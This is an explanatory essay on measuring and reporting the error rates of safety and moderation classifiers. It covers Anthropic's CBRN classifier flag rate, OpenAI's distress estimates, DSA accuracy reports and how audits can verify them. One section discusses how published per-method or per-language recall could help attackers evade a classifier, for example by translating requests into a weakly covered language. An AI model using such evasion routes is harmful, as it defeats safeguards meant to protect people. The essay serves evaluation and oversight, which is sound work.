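Anthropic's figure of 0.05% is the share of queries, 1 in 2,000, flagged by a classifier system designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports this result for production traffic to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The system ran as a shadow deployment, meaning it classified live traffic but its results did not affect the service.

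The figure has no sampling error if it counts all the traffic, but like a pixel count in mapping, it uses no reference labels. It still puts an upper limit on the false positive rate, because there can't be more false flags than flags. If at least 99% of queries were harmless, the false positive rate was at most 0.0505%. This limit is useful to customers who worry that the system will block legitimate work.

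The flag rate puts an upper limit on precision only if we know something about prevalence. If 1 query in 20,000 were a real violation, at least nine in ten flags would be false. But if violations were more common than flags, every flag could be correct.

The flag rate doesn't measure recall. A program that flagged 1 query in 2,000 at random would have the same flag rate but catch only 1 violation in 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues look for missed attacks in separate tests, which don't measure recall on live traffic.

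*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the paper, gives 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", whereas the paper counts all queries. The two rates are nearly equal if violations are very rare, but Anthropic could have measured the rate on all queries without labels and would have needed labels to measure the rate on harmless ones.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the original system's rate of 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues also list a production refusal rate of 0.073% for their own version of the previous generation, and the drop from that rate is 32%.

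Anthropic could estimate precision by having reviewers label a random sample of the flagged queries, where its retention rules allow this. With 400 labels, the standard error would be at most 2.5 percentage points. Estimating recall would also require a large sample of unflagged queries.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many users and how many messages showed signs of serious distress.

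| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The first column suggests how many people may need help, and the second suggests how much of the model's work involves such conversations. In the suicide row, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The rows can't be added together because one person may show several signs.

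Classification errors can affect the two columns very differently. Suppose OpenAI counts a user if at least one of their messages in the week is labelled positive, and its classifier wrongly labels 1 harmless message in 100,000. Those false labels would account for about a tenth of the 0.01% of messages counted as showing signs of psychosis or mania. But a user who sends 50 harmless messages a week would have a 0.05% chance of at least one false label. If most users sent that many and the errors were independent, false labels could account for most of the 0.07% of users counted.

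OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to achieve useful recall, and that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. But it gives no error rates or intervals, so readers can't tell whether the true rate behind its 0.07% estimate is closer to 0.02% or 0.2%. The estimates are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

In the same announcement, OpenAI reports that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory responses in production traffic by 65% to 80%, depending on the area. This figure describes the model's behaviour, not the classifier's accuracy, and it may not hold for sensitive conversations that OpenAI's tools missed. On a separate test of over 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, automated graders scored the new model at 92% compliance and the old one at 27%. OpenAI warns that error rates on such tests do not represent average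 traffic, because it chose examples likely to provoke bad responses.

### Precision checks from a single stratum

A report can disclose its method well and still have too little data for some of its conclusions. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compared an expert ranking of security risks with a record of real incidents. Three language models sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 risk categories. Of these, 6,297 were security incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 342 were harms from a database of AI controversies.

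People checked 323 of the models' labels by hand to measure precision, which ranged from 13% to 93% across categories. All 323 came from the security incidents. A random sample of the same size from the whole collection would have included about 17 of the AI harms.

The gap matters because the security incidents are technical advisories and the AI harms are summaries of news stories, which are written very differently. A model that detects data leaks in advisories may miss them in news stories, so its precision on the security incidents can't be assumed to hold for the AI harms.

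Lambros and Wilson acknowledge this limitation. For AI harms, their statistical model starts by assuming that any precision between 0% and 100% is equally likely. Recall on AI harms was also unmeasured for 16 of the 20 categories, so they assumed it was probably around 1%. These assumptions widen the intervals, which is more honest than borrowing the figures from security incidents, but they also heavily influence the results for AI harms.

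They also disclose that they had checked only one label in one category, for which they report a precision of 33%, with an interval from 3% to 78%. If they had given only the 33%, readers could not have known whether it was based on one check or hundreds.

The collection is also limited as a sampling frame because it contains only incidents that someone reported to a public database. Even perfect labels would describe those incidents, not all the incidents that occurred.

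### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 15(1)(e) of the EU's Digital Services Act asks online services for "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues point out that this wording leaves three choices open:

- The metric could be overall accuracy, precision, recall or something else.
- The reference labels could follow the law or the platform's own rules. Platforms already apply their own rules daily, but reviewers without legal training may be unable to apply a legal definition of hate speech.
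- The test set could be all visible content, or only the content that users have reported as illegal.

An early draft of the reporting template asked only for an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate", which would have let companies choose whichever figures made them look best.

The final template, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), largely settled the choice of metric by giving accuracy, precision and recall separate rows. Companies fill in these rows for all automated moderation, for action on their own initiative, and for the handling of users' notices. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also report the figures for each official language. A company that later corrects its report must explain the change and keep the old version public for the five-year retention period.

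The template's table has a column for the value and one for contextual information, but none for the sample size, the confidence interval or the make-up of the test set. The regulation encourages but doesn't require companies to publish a separate document on their methods.

The first reports in this format were due at the end of February 2026 and, for the largest platforms, cover July to December 2025. Accuracy is much harder to compare across platforms than the number of moderation decisions, which the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) notes readers can now compare easily.

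### Do the reported figures fit together?

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected accuracy figures from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. Most look excellent, with precision and recall above 90%, but Facebook reported a recall of 52% and YouTube 0.15%.

It would be a mistake to conclude that TikTok's classifiers are much better than Facebook's. The three metrics together imply what share of the tested items were violations, and this share differs enormously between platforms. Let *P* be that share, *A* the accuracy, *p* the precision and *r* the recall. Missed violations make up *P*(1 − *r*) of the test set, and false flags make up *P* × *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*. Together they are all the errors, so they add up to 1 − *A*, and

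*P* = (1 − *A*) / (1 − *r* + *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*)

For the example service, this gives the correct prevalence of 0.29%. The table applies it to the platforms' reported figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
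| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

Violations surely don't make up three quarters of the posts on X or 96% of the videos on TikTok. If each platform's metrics came from a single error matrix, the platforms must have tested their systems on material already selected as suspicious. Recall measured on such a set leaves out every violation that wasn't selected. If the example service tested its classifier only on flagged conversations and near misses, its measured recall would be 62.5% instead of 52%, because the violations that are hardest to find would not count.

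Snapchat's figures can't all come from a single error matrix. A precision of 94% and a recall of 95% imply an accuracy of at least about 89%, even after allowing for rounding, but Snapchat reported a lower one. The company may have calculated the metrics on different items or averaged them in different ways. Trujillo and colleagues gave Snapchat's report five out of five for consistency because they mainly scored whether counts and categories match, and didn't check the accuracy metrics against each other.

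Facebook's recall of 52% may therefore be more informative than TikTok's 93.8%, since Facebook's implied test set looks much more like ordinary traffic. But a plausible share of violations in the test set doesn't prove that the sample was random. YouTube's 0.15% is hard to interpret. Taken literally, it means that YouTube's automated systems caught about 1 violation in 670, but the figure may cover only a narrow part of those systems.

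It is also unclear which decisions some of the figures cover. The Act requires platforms to submit a record of each moderation decision to a public database. Trujillo and colleagues compared these records with the reports. Excluding advertisements, YouTube reported taking 29.95 million actions on its own initiative to enforce its rules, but the database held records of about 170,000. Facebook's two counts differed by about 7%.

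The figures by language are incomplete too. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest reported by neither. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content. A figure for a country is a poor substitute for one for each language where people post in several languages.

The reports create a perverse incentive to test on suspicious material rather than on a random sample of all traffic. A company that uses a random sample will probably report a much lower recall and look worse to anyone who compares the figures. A column for the share of violations in the test set would show much of the difference between the tests.

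### Confidentiality and evasion

Tyukavina and colleagues recommend publishing the reference label of every sampled unit, so that others can check them. They allow an exception for data meant to test maps from several producers, who could otherwise train on the labels. The assessors should then explain prominently why they are withholding the labels, and publish other evidence of quality, such as how often interpreters agreed.

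Safety teams also need to keep labelled conversations out of training data, and users' privacy is an even stronger reason not to publish them. They can still publish totals, such as the nine numbers for the example service, which contain no one's conversation. Small categories need more care because a single violation in a rare language could point to a particular person. The company could merge such categories or give the details only to an auditor.

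People who want to evade a classifier could also use its published error rates. From an overall recall of 52%, they would learn only that the classifier misses nearly half of violations. Recall for each method of disguise would be much more useful to them, because they could see which method to try. Without those figures, they would have to experiment, and each attempt takes time and risks a ban.

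Deciding whether to publish recall for each language is harder. If recall is low in one language, attackers would learn to translate their requests into it, but its speakers would also learn that they have less protection. The Digital Services Act favours disclosing these figures, at least for the largest platforms. A reasonable compromise would be to publish overall figures and broad breakdowns on schedule, and to give results for specific methods of evasion only to regulators and auditors until the company has fixed the weakness. The company has to keep its sampling key secret during sampling, but it has little reason to hide the sampling rates.

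### What an outside audit should check

Outside audits matter more when details are confidential, but some provide more assurance than others. Barnett read internal documents and interviewed YouTube's staff. This kind of audit can reveal a bad formula or a badly designed sample, but not whether someone carried out a good design dishonestly.

On the example service, a dishonest employee could raise estimated recall from 52% to 62.5% by deleting the two violations from the clearly harmless sample, leaving 4,998 of the 5,000 labels. The report would look normal, and its formulas would be correct.

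An auditor could detect this by checking the selection. If the service chooses conversations with a keyed hash function, it could give the auditor the secret key before the week begins. Afterwards, the auditor would use the key to hash the identifiers of all the week's conversations and confirm that every selected conversation is in the labelled file. This doesn't require reading any conversations, but the auditor would have to compare the list of identifiers with another record, such as billing data, to make sure the list is complete.

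The auditor's own reviewers should then label a random subset without seeing the classifier's flags or the original labels. The subset should include conversations that the company's reviewers called harmless, because a company that wants high recall benefits from overlooking violations the classifier missed. Finally, the auditor should recalculate the published figures from the labels. The company may have to pay for the audit, as Google did for Barnett's review, but the auditor should choose the subset and be free to publish the result.
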